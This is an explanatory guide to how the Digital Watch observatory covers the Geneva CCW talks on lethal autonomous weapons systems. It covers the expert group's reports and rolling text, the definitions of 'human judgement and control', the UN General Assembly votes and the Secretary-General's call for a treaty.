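# How Digital Watch tracks the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems

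## What Digital Watch is and how the Geneva talks work

Digital Watch is an online observatory of digital policy. Its staff follow negotiations, court cases and conferences on subjects from cybersecurity to e-commerce, and publish short accounts of them. They also follow the United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Governments have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The governments have not agreed on whether to adopt new binding rules.

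### Who runs it, and why it covers weapons

Digital Watch is part of the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP). Switzerland's Federal Department of Foreign Affairs and Federal Office of Communications initiated the platform in 2014 and sit on its steering committee with the canton of Geneva, according to the platform's *About GIP*. DiploFoundation does the day-to-day work. The governments of Malta and Switzerland established this non-profit, according to the Global Forum for Media Development's *DiploFoundation and GIP Digital Watch*. In its website footer, Digital Watch credits the Swiss Confederation and the canton of Geneva for their support.

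The observatory opened on 28 September 2015, in Geneva and online, according to the Internet Society's *New resource*. It sorts its subjects by a scheme that Jovan Kurbalija of DiploFoundation drew up in 1997, according to Digital Watch's *Five years of digital policy* (2020). Digital Watch now covers more than 50 issues and has a team of over 30 experts.

Digital Watch's Swiss connection matters more for this subject than for most, because one of its backers had a stake in how the talks came out. A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, presided when the CCW parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do about LAWS. The Swiss foreign ministry then issued a release welcoming the result as "a significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduced the release beneath a much less enthusiastic press report.

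LAWS fit the Geneva Internet Platform's aim of working across separate policy fields, even though Digital Watch grew out of internet governance. The platform gives technology, security and human rights as examples of these fields, and LAWS belong to all three. It also set out to help small and developing countries follow what happens in Geneva, including those that cannot afford a permanent mission there. A written account of a week's talks is very useful to these governments.

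Artificial intelligence is the more direct link. When the expert group on LAWS first met, in November 2017, Digital Watch (2017) listed the meeting in its newsletter under "New technologies (IoT, AI, etc.)", alongside items on a chatbot granted official residence in Tokyo and Waymo's driverless cars. The label fits only loosely because, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) points out, a weapon can act autonomously on pre-set rules without any AI.

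### Where the site covers LAWS

Digital Watch spreads its coverage of the talks over six kinds of page:

- The overview page, Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, is the place to start. It has the expert group's mandate, digests of its annual reports and a list of meeting dates.
- An event notice tells readers what is coming. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* gave the dates, the agenda and two side events, down to the room number.
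- A session report summarises a single sitting or side event afterwards. The format goes back to the observatory's first months, when Digital Watch's *Open forum* (2015) covered one of DiploFoundation's own events.
- A short news update records one development, for readers who want to keep up without following the meetings.
- The monthly newsletter sets the talks beside everything else that happened in digital policy that month. It dates from 2015, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Geneva Digital Watch newsletter*.
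- The entry in the emerging technology directory, Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, is a profile for someone who only needs to know what the body is and which policy options it has discussed.

"GGE" stands for Group of Governmental Experts, a format the UN uses for more than one body. The November 2017 newsletter, for example, opens with a different GGE, on information security, which had ended without consensus. "GGE on LAWS" is therefore a safer term than "GGE" for searching the site.

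### The convention and its expert group

The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention sets general terms and separate protocols set the rules on particular weapons, so a government can join the treaty without accepting all of its rules. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties, which the treaty calls High Contracting Parties. Of these, 117 have accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons and 111 the protocol on blinding lasers.

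Such rules can be narrow. The encyclopedia article *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the laser protocol bans parties from transferring blinding weapons to anyone, but does not cover lasers that blind only as a side effect. An agreement on LAWS could become another protocol. It would not cover every country, because Iran, North Korea and Indonesia are outside the CCW, and Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam signed it but never became parties.

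In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about autonomous weapons in a report to the Human Rights Council. UNODA credits him with being the first of the UN's independent experts to do so. That same year, the CCW parties took up the issue and told their chairperson to call an informal meeting of experts. Informal expert meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and their reports went to the parties.

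The parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 at their Fifth Review Conference, a larger meeting they normally hold every five years. The group first met on 13–17 November 2017 and has met every year since.

The informal meetings were for discussion, but since 2024 the expert group has had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This means drafting the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether the agreement will be a treaty or something weaker. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026, according to Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired it in those years. His remarks are in a machine-generated transcript of a September 2026 session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

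Every party may attend the group's meetings, despite a name that suggests a small panel of specialists. States outside the CCW, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may also attend, as observers (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Observers can submit working papers and suggest wording, but they have no say in the consensus. In January 2026, Robert in den Bosch held an online consultation to take them through the latest changes to the draft.

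### One objection is enough

Consensus in the CCW means that a proposal passes without a vote if no party objects. A government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent. Any single country can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

At the opening of the Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). One objection was enough to delay even this procedural decision. Russia's later objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report. Around 100 countries wanted binding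 rules that week, but under consensus they could not overrule the rest.

A state rarely has to go that far. Delegations know that a single objection can block the text, so the possibility alone is enough to change the wording. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but Austria's delegate complained days later that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

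The consensus rule has some merit. In den Bosch argued, in the same United Nations session, that the CCW lets states with very different security outlooks and technical capabilities deal with one another directly. Russia, China and the United Kingdom all welcomed the September report, which seems unlikely to have happened under majority voting. But Chronicle.lu cites observers and former military officials who think states should be ready to consider a process outside the current framework.

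### Who decides what

The expert group can draft text and make recommendations, but it cannot open treaty negotiations or extend its own mandate. The CCW parties decide on its mandate at their yearly meeting or at a Review Conference. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, describes how the November 2025 meeting lasted one day instead of three and dealt with administrative and procedural decisions. The group's 2026 sessions still depended on a decision made at that meeting.

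The UN General Assembly in New York is separate from the Geneva talks. It can recommend a course of action or start its own consultations, as it did with resolution 79/62, but its votes do not bind the CCW. The expert group's chair, in den Bosch, briefed those consultations in the statement *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The Assembly's 2025 resolution supported the expert group's mandate without prejudging the outcome, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that wanted the resolution to go much further.

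### What makes a weapon autonomous

UNODA describes a loitering munition, also known as a kamikaze drone, as a device that carries a warhead, waits around a preset area, and attacks once a target appears. Sometimes an operator on the ground finds the target, so a person has chosen what to hit and the drone is similar to a slow guided missile. In other cases, the drone's own sensors detect something that matches a target description and the drone dives, and it may destroy a vehicle that no person has looked at.

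The talks are about sensor-driven attacks. In December 2025 the expert group's working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally characterised a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system counts even if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, as when a commander programs the drone to look for one type of tank in one valley. A system that only wrecks equipment or injures people also counts. Read literally, the word "can" means that a drone with this capability qualifies even when an operator is choosing its targets.

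States have argued over this wording for years because it determines whose weapons any new rules would cover. UNODA includes missile defence and sentry systems among weapons with autonomous functions, and even mines, which act on a trigger once someone has armed them. By that standard, such weapons have existed for decades. Yet in 2017 Digital Watch reported that the expert group had acknowledged that nobody had yet developed fully autonomous weapons, and some participants therefore called a ban premature. The two statements are compatible because UNODA counts any weapon with autonomous functions, while the expert group was referring only to full autonomy, a standard high enough to exclude every existing weapon.

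Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed what constitutes LAWS as one of the key disagreements. Stop Killer Robots wants the word "lethal" removed from the term when states come to negotiate a legal instrument, arguing that lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it.

The group's September 2026 report contains a characterisation, and the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that the parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons. UNODA's explainer, which does not mention that report, says no commonly agreed definition exists. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a characterisation lets a group proceed with its work. In the December 2025 draft, states also kept the right to modify their characterisation later and to exclude certain types of system.

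### The law that already applies

The expert group assesses LAWS against international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of the law's requirements come up constantly. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target or choosing another moment.

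Recognising a tank from the air depends on sensors and software, but deciding whether to strike it when a bus has just stopped alongside requires a judgement about proportionality, and somebody has to answer for that decision. The GGE on LAWS draft places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". According to Digital Watch's directory entry, the group agreed early on that international humanitarian law applies in full to LAWS. Its members disagree most about what, if anything, to add to that law.

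## Finding out what the expert group has agreed

Digital Watch's overview page summarizes each annual report from 2017 to 2023, so it is the quickest place to find out what the expert group agreed in those years. It is much less useful for later years. The newest copy that turns up in a search dates from 19 July 2025, before the group's September session, though Digital Watch may have revised the live page since then. A reader with the 2025 copy needs other sources for the December 2025 draft and the report the group adopted in September 2026.

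### The annual reports from 2017 to 2023

At its first session, in 2017, the group agreed that international humanitarian law applies in full to LAWS and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. In 2018 it drew up a set of possible principles, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons and that risk assessment should be part of design and testing.

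The group adopted these guiding principles in 2019, adding one on how people and machines interact, and the CCW parties endorsed them the same year. There are 11, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, which a former member of the US delegation wrote. The overview page has only an extract, but the full list is in the group's 2019 report.

The group then failed twice to agree on a substantive report. Its 2020 round lasted until April 2021 and produced none. After three more sessions in 2021, states could not even agree on how to describe their discussions. Both times the chair wrote a summary instead.

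The overview page is easiest to misread in its digest of the 2020 summary, which is one of the longest on the page. The digest lists seven points as a possible basis for consensus. The chair thought states might agree to these points, but they had not done so. At least one of the points, the rule that the law binds states and people rather than machines, did last.

In the short 2022 report, states agreed that they are responsible for any unlawful act involving these weapons, and that the people who plan and carry out attacks must follow the law. The overview page gives the same session dates and the same origin for that year's mandate as the GGE on LAWS's official *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

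In 2023 the group was more specific, saying that states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations. For example, a commander might send a drone to attack only radar sites in one valley for half an hour, rather than letting it attack whatever it finds until its fuel runs out. States should also train operators and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. Digital Watch's news update *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* repeats the digest almost word for word, so it is no use as a second source.

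### The four policy options

In 2018 the group recorded four options for what states could do about LAWS, and it was still leaving the choice open in September 2026. To see how the options differ, suppose that states want every LAWS to have an off switch that works in time, a measure that the December 2025 draft includes.

- A legally binding instrument would oblige every state that joined it to fit the switch. A member that fielded a drone without one would be breaking international law.
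- A political declaration would be a public promise to fit the switch. A state that broke the promise would face criticism but no legal consequences.
- Further work on existing law would leave every state's obligations as they are. States might publish a guide to the law that recommends the switch as good practice.
- With no new measures, each state would decide for itself whether the law already requires a switch.

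States could combine some of these options, as the chair noted in the 2020 summary. For instance, a declaration could come first and a treaty later. The 2020 version of the binding option came with a call for a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons in the meantime. By 2022, the list on the overview page had five entries because it had a separate one for prohibiting and regulating LAWS on the basis of humanitarian law.

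Digital Watch's update *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report* mentions four proposals but lists only three. It omits "no further legal measures", so a reader could wrongly conclude that every state wanted something new. The overview page lists all four, as does the following year's update, Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting*.

### Checking the mandate and the dates

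The July 2025 copy gives the group's mandate as 2024 and 2025, but Just Security gives it as 2024 to 2026. In September 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also described the group as two years into a three-year mandate.

In 2023, the CCW parties asked the group to report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, but also to finish as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025, as in den Bosch explained in his briefing. The mandate therefore ran for three years, and 2025 was only the preferred finishing date. The overview page describes the task correctly, and its wording agrees with the quotation in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). It leaves out the deadline, which is probably why the mandate was given as a year too short.

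Digital Watch's notice for the March 2026 session could also mislead readers about the group's mandate, which dates from 2023 and is set out in CCW/MSP/2023/7, paragraph 20. The notice describes the group as meeting under a decision of November 2025, with a mandate for 10 days of talks, which sounds like a new one-year mandate. The 2025 decision fixed the dates of the 2026 sessions, as UNODA's page for the meeting shows.

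Digital Watch's notice for March 2019, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE LAWS)*, has a plainer mistake. It still describes the group as due to report to the CCW parties' 2017 meeting, probably because somebody reused the text of an older notice. The session dates, 25–29 March, match those on the overview page.

### How the rolling text works

Before 2024 the group had a new mandate every year. According to Just Security, the group would keep whatever had consensus at the end of the second week, drop the rest, and lose much of that progress when it started again the next year. The three-year mandate allowed it to keep working on a single draft.

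That draft is the rolling text. In den Bosch proposed it at the second session of 2024, combining what states had suggested at the first, and kept revising it as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, plus reworked passages from September. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) explains that the text is divided by subject into sections known as boxes. Box I, for example, is about what counts as a LAWS.

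No version of the rolling text is an agreement. The December 2025 draft opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could accept a sentence in March and reject it in September. Square brackets mark words that lack even provisional support. The draft has only one bracketed phrase, at the start of the characterisation. It begins "Within the scope of the application of the CCW" and goes on to limit the characterisation to these elements. With this phrase included, the characterisation would be hard to treat as a general definition for use elsewhere. Delegations have to settle any brackets before they adopt a text. In den Bosch later described the adopted characterisation as one "within the framework of the CCW", so the limit seems to have survived in substance.

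The overview page covers only the 8 November 2024 version, mostly by subject. To follow changes in the wording, a reader has to compare the documents. UNODA's page for the 2026 sessions has the last two rolling texts, two drafts of the report and the final report, numbered CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The agreed elements are in the report's conclusions. Three publications that quote or compare the 2026 versions are also useful: Just Security; *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!; and *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh 21.

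Two pieces of wording show how much could change:

| Version | How the weapon's parts fit together | The human role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | "integrated combination" | "context-appropriate human control and judgement" (Digital Watch's summary) |
| 18 December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| 5 June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "human judgment and control" |
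| Final report, 4 September 2026 | components "operating together" | "control and human judgement" |

### What counts as a LAWS

The overview page has only the words "Characterisation of a LAWS" for the November 2024 draft. By December 2025 the chair had added "functionally" and removed a separate definition of "lethal", according to Acheson.

Paragraph 25 of the final report replaces December's "functionally integrated combination" with a combination of weapons and components "operating together". In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording meant much the same and avoided a term that they understood differently. Aurel Sari disagrees in the EJIL: Talk! post. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they could still be operating together. On Sari's reading, a sensor in a large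 network might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can feed data into an attack. States might then have to review the sensor's legality as they would a new weapon's. Sari does not think such a wide reading is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether states intended it.

The final report also restored the condition that the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft did not include this condition. On 4 September, a few hours before adoption, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the new paragraph, which is recorded in a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The test is what a system is capable of doing, regardless of what it was designed for. A drone that can kill therefore counts even when its user sends it against an empty radar station. A system that could not kill anyone would seem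 to fall outside the characterisation.

The final report also adds a sentence about a "specific group of targets" to the rule on preset target parameters, which in den Bosch explained as a group that the people running the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon apparently does not count as a LAWS if a commander sends it against one particular column of tanks, but it does if the commander sends it to attack tanks in general and the weapon selects which ones.

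In den Bosch called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", so states still have no final definition.

### "Human judgement and control"

The summary of the November 2024 draft on Digital Watch's overview page includes a prohibition on using LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The December 2025 draft has no such prohibition. Under that draft, human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use of LAWS complies with the law, and states "should" ensure it through measures such as a responsible chain of command and limits on where the weapon can operate. A reader who relied on the overview page would therefore think the draft was stricter than it had become.

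"Context-appropriate" means that the amount of human involvement depends on the situation. A ship's defences against incoming missiles may have to react in seconds, far from any civilians, while a drone over a town may need a person to look at each target. Under the June 2026 draft, according to Just Security, states would weigh factors from the operational context to the weapon's capabilities, and would not need to keep constant direct control.

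Pakistan set out the difference between "judgement" and "control" at the September 2025 session. Hankyoreh 21 explains that judgement is deciding whether an attack meets the requirements of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Control is the power to act on those decisions, for example by stopping an attack already under way. A person who can see that a bus has pulled up beside the target, but cannot call the drone back, has judgement without control.

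In the final report the phrase became "control and human judgement", a change that delegations argued over. "Human" applied to both nouns in the old order but clearly applies only to judgement in the new one. Portugal, Pakistan and others objected that a machine might therefore exercise control by itself. Digital Watch's 2024 summary also puts control first, but it keeps "human" in front of both.

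Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate also said that every "must" in the text only reflects obligations that a state already has. It is therefore risky to read the report as a list of new duties, even where its language sounds strict.

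### What the group cut from the final report

Hankyoreh 21 compared the June draft with the final report, which became public on 14 September, and found that the group had removed several safeguards. Four of them are especially important:

- a ban on using LAWS if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires
- a commitment not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot be used lawfully
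- a requirement that states be able to predict, trace and explain what the weapons do
- a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself

The United States objected that the ban on unpredictable weapons was redundant, because another clause already required states to use LAWS lawfully. Israel argued that the law requires an attacker to make a reasonable assessment of expected harm, not to foresee everything a weapon will do. Austria replied that the ban had been in the text for a long time without objection. The American argument has some force, since a general duty to obey the law covers unpredictable weapons, but engineers and commanders would have known what to check from an explicit test.

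In den Bosch explained on 3 September why the clause on making and acquiring weapons was dropped. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations could not accept "shall" because they considered it treaty language. He thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He therefore took the paragraph out and suggested that it might return in future negotiations.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, was less positive about the adopted report than it had been about the draft. Its statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), called the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the adopted text does not fully reflect the group's progress but is still a sufficient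 foundation for starting treaty negotiations.

In den Bosch addressed the same complaint, without naming Human Rights Watch, when he presented the report a few days later. He said that the report was no single delegation's preferred outcome and that the concessions were "not a loss", according to the United Nations transcript. He and Human Rights Watch seem to be judging the report by different standards. It is a retreat from the June draft, but a clear success compared with 2020 and 2021, when the group could not agree on a substantive report at all. It was also enough for the Review Conference in November 2026, which agreed to start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

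## Following the General Assembly votes and the Secretary-General's call for a treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on LAWS in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each with more than 150 states in favour, and a fourth has passed its committee stage. Over the same period, Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called for a treaty. A search of Digital Watch found only one clause about the votes, in a newsletter, though other pages may exist. The UN publishes the resolutions and most of the voting figures, so its records are a better place to start.

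### What the resolutions did

A draft resolution goes to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, and then to the full Assembly in plenary. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 1 November 2023: 164–5–8 | 22 December 2023: 152–4–11 | Asked the Secretary-General for a report |
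| 79/62 | 5 November 2024: 161–3–13 | 2 December 2024: 166–3–15 | Created consultations in New York |
| 80/57 | 6 November 2025: 156–5–8 | 1 December 2025: 164–6–7 | Asked the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument |

Resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), required little of governments. It told the Secretary-General to collect views from states, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and encouraged the expert group to keep improving its understanding of the issues. Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reports that many of the governments and organisations that replied were frustrated by the group's lack of notable progress.

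Resolution 79/62 created a second forum for talks, in New York. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, Stop Killer Robots welcomed these consultations as the first to include all states. This mattered because about a third of UN members are outside the CCW. In May 2025, 96 states attended. The campaign then urged states to meet again in New York and pass a more ambitious resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026.

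Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), encourages "further exchanges" but sets no place or date for them. It goes further on the Geneva talks than the 2023 text did, because it asks the CCW parties to work towards completing the expert group's elements "with a view to future negotiations". Austria tabled the resolution with 30 co-sponsors, including Switzerland and Malta, the two governments that established DiploFoundation. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists the co-sponsors.

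In October 2026 the First Committee approved the next resolution with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Searches in early December found no report of a vote in the full Assembly. The Assembly may not have voted yet, since its 2023 vote took place on 22 December.

Other resolutions are easy to mistake for these. On the day it adopted 80/57, the Assembly also voted on AI in the military domain (167–5–5) and on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons (118–9–44), according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The resolution on military AI set up its own informal exchanges in Geneva, separate from the expert group's sessions.

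### Who opposed them and who changed position

Only Russia and Belarus voted against all three resolutions. India and Mali joined them in 2023. In 2024 the only other state to vote against was North Korea, which had abstained the year before. India abstained that year and Mali voted in favour, according to the state-by-state record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

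The most important change came in 2025, when the United States voted against resolution 80/57 after voting for resolution 79/62. Burundi made the same switch, Israel went from abstaining to voting against, and Argentina went from voting in favour to abstaining. China abstained every time.

The United States' reasons for its vote on LAWS are harder to find than its reasons for also turning against a separate resolution on military AI that autumn. It said the military AI resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The same thinking may lie behind the LAWS vote, but the statement was not about that resolution.

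Besides Israel, eight states that abstained in 2024 did not abstain in 2025: Estonia, Fiji, India, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Syria and Ukraine. They may not all have switched to voting in favour. The UN press release lists only the states that opposed the resolution or abstained, and 16 of the 193 members cast no vote, so some of the eight may have been absent.

A vote in favour does not mean that a government wants a treaty. Much of the committee debate in 2023 was about where states should discuss LAWS. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the United States rejected any parallel process that would undermine the expert group. A year later, the United States voted for the resolution that created the New York consultations. South Africa also wanted to protect the integrity of the group's work, while Brazil thought the group might benefit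 from the views of a wider audience. Russia called the group the ideal forum and said the resolution undermined it.

### Why committee and plenary totals differ

The same 193 states can vote at both stages, but some delegations miss one of the votes or change their position between the two. In 2024 the total rose from 161 to 166 because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2023 it fell from 164 to 152. Such shifts are routine. Support for a 2025 resolution on an arms race in outer space, for example, rose from 174 to 177, according to Reaching Critical Will, which lists both totals for that year's resolutions.

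A delegation that missed a vote can tell the UN afterwards how it meant to vote, but this does not change the official result.

Mixing up the two stages can create a trend that isn't there. Human Rights Watch (2024) correctly called the 166 plenary votes for resolution 79/62 a record, up from 152 the year before, but support in the committee fell slightly that year, from 164 to 161. Turnout explains most of the apparent growth. Including abstentions, 184 states took part in the 2024 plenary vote, compared with 167 in 2023. The share in favour was between 90% and 93% in all six votes from 2023 to 2025, and was lowest in the 2024 plenary vote.

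The 163 votes of October 2026 should therefore be compared with the 156 in the committee a year earlier, an increase of seven. Comparing them with the 164 votes in the 2025 plenary would wrongly suggest that support fell.

### Why a majority in New York cannot start negotiations in Geneva

The Assembly's votes do not bind the CCW, where a single party such as Russia can block negotiations from starting, no matter how many states want them. This is why resolution 80/57 only "calls upon" the CCW parties to act.

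Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that the CCW parties did not commit to negotiating a protocol when they set the expert group's three-year mandate in November 2023. It accused a handful of major military powers of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block such negotiations.

The Assembly could open treaty negotiations outside the CCW. It did so for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was adopted in 2017 and had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them with nuclear weapons. A treaty on LAWS negotiated this way could be stricter than anything adopted by consensus, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join. None of the three resolutions opens such negotiations.

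### The Secretary-General's call for a treaty

In July 2023, Guterres urged states in a policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*, to conclude a legally binding instrument on LAWS by 2026. On 5 October 2023, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly asked governments to launch negotiations and finish them by 2026, according to Computer Weekly. The First Committee took its first vote on LAWS less than four weeks later.

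The Secretary-General repeated his deadline for a treaty in August 2024, in the report that resolution 78/241 had requested (document A/79/88), and again in a message to the New York consultations in May 2025. The Assembly was more cautious. Its 2023 resolution recognised his "efforts" under the New Agenda for Peace without mentioning a treaty. The 2025 resolution notes his calls to begin negotiating one, but does not endorse them or mention the deadline. It also notes his remark that the work in the CCW is moving in the right direction, which both supporters and opponents of a treaty could quote.

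On 25 August 2026, six days before the expert group's last session, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal. They said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people autonomously, and that the Review Conference in November offered the clearest path towards binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). The news agency added that neither the UN nor the ICRC had confirmed any use of such weapons on the battlefield.

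By then there was no realistic chance of a treaty in 2026. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, in his video message to the Review Conference, urged states to move towards negotiating one. The conference agreed to develop rules by 2028 but left open whether they would be legally binding.

### A ban on all such weapons, or on some of them

Guterres is asking for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Resolution 80/57 mentions this "two-tier approach." *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, an analysis from the American Society of International Law, finds the same idea in resolution 79/62.

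The first tier in the New Agenda for Peace is weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in line with humanitarian law. A likely example is a drone swarm that hunts for anyone carrying a rifle in a crowded city and cannot be called back. The second tier is all other autonomous weapons. A navy could probably keep a gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself, but the treaty might require a sailor to supervise it and might limit where and when it could fire. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit both the swarm and the gun.

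News reports and campaign material often use "ban" for either idea. In December 2024 Human Rights Watch called for "a new treaty to ban" killer robots, although in January it had asked for a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons. The Associated Press was more careful in August 2026, reporting that the joint appeal stopped short of a blanket ban. If a headline says that the UN wants to ban killer robots but the article also mentions restrictions or regulations, it is probably describing the two-tier approach.

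### What Digital Watch published

Digital Watch mentions the votes in one clause of the AI news summary in issue 86 of its newsletter, from February 2024, saying that the General Assembly adopted a resolution on LAWS. This is correct, but the newsletter does not give the resolution's date, number, vote or contents, so a reader could not tell that the resolution asked only for a report. A monthly digest has to be brief, but the same issue has several paragraphs on a Netflix documentary about cryptocurrency fraud.

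Two fuller articles are on the website of Civil Society Alliances for Digital Empowerment (CADE), a project co-funded by the European Union and led by DiploFoundation, the organisation behind Digital Watch. The more useful article covers the committee vote of November 2023. It names every state that opposed the draft or abstained, and summarises what ten countries said in the debate. However, one ambiguous sentence could be read as saying that Russia criticised the resolution for failing to acknowledge that international law applies to these weapons. The adopted text states in its first paragraph that it does.

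The other article, CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is about 78/241 itself. Its date and vote are right, as is its account of the report that the Assembly requested. Compared with the resolution, it has several gaps:

- It says that the Assembly highlighted a "need" to address the problem, where the resolution says "urgent need".
- It leaves out the passage recognising that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Without it, the text seems more hostile to the technology than it is.
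- Its introduction says that the law applies to "lethal" autonomous weapons systems. The resolution does not use that word in the passage, so its statement covers more weapons.
- It names only three of the 11 states that abstained.
- It does not mention that the Assembly put LAWS on the next year's agenda, which prepared the way for 79/62.

These gaps don't make the article wrong about what the Assembly decided. They matter more to readers who want to quote the resolution or compare it with later ones, and those readers can consult the official text, which is only two pages long.

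Digital Watch may have covered the Secretary-General's appeals in separate news updates. Searching for "Guterres" or "Red Cross" and the date of an appeal is more likely to find these updates than searching for the resolutions.

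## Working out what states and campaigners want

Digital Watch's session reports are the best place on the site to find out what individual states want, but they are more useful for learning what was argued than who argued it. The reports on the expert group's March 2019 session name a state mainly when it had submitted a written paper, and otherwise usually refer to "a delegation". Readers need a second source to attribute a view to a state, and newer sources for the positions states took in 2025 and 2026.

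### Who gets named

Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) has a separate report for each half-day sitting. The report on the first morning names Russia, Australia and Japan when summarising their papers. It does not name the delegation that wanted to spend less time on the human role in the use of force, although this preference would have been a useful clue to the delegation's policy.

On the first afternoon, Digital Watch named only the Red Cross and the three countries behind one paper: Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg. On the second morning, it named the United States and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, again in connection with their papers. Papers are probably easier to attribute than speeches because they have an author and a document number.

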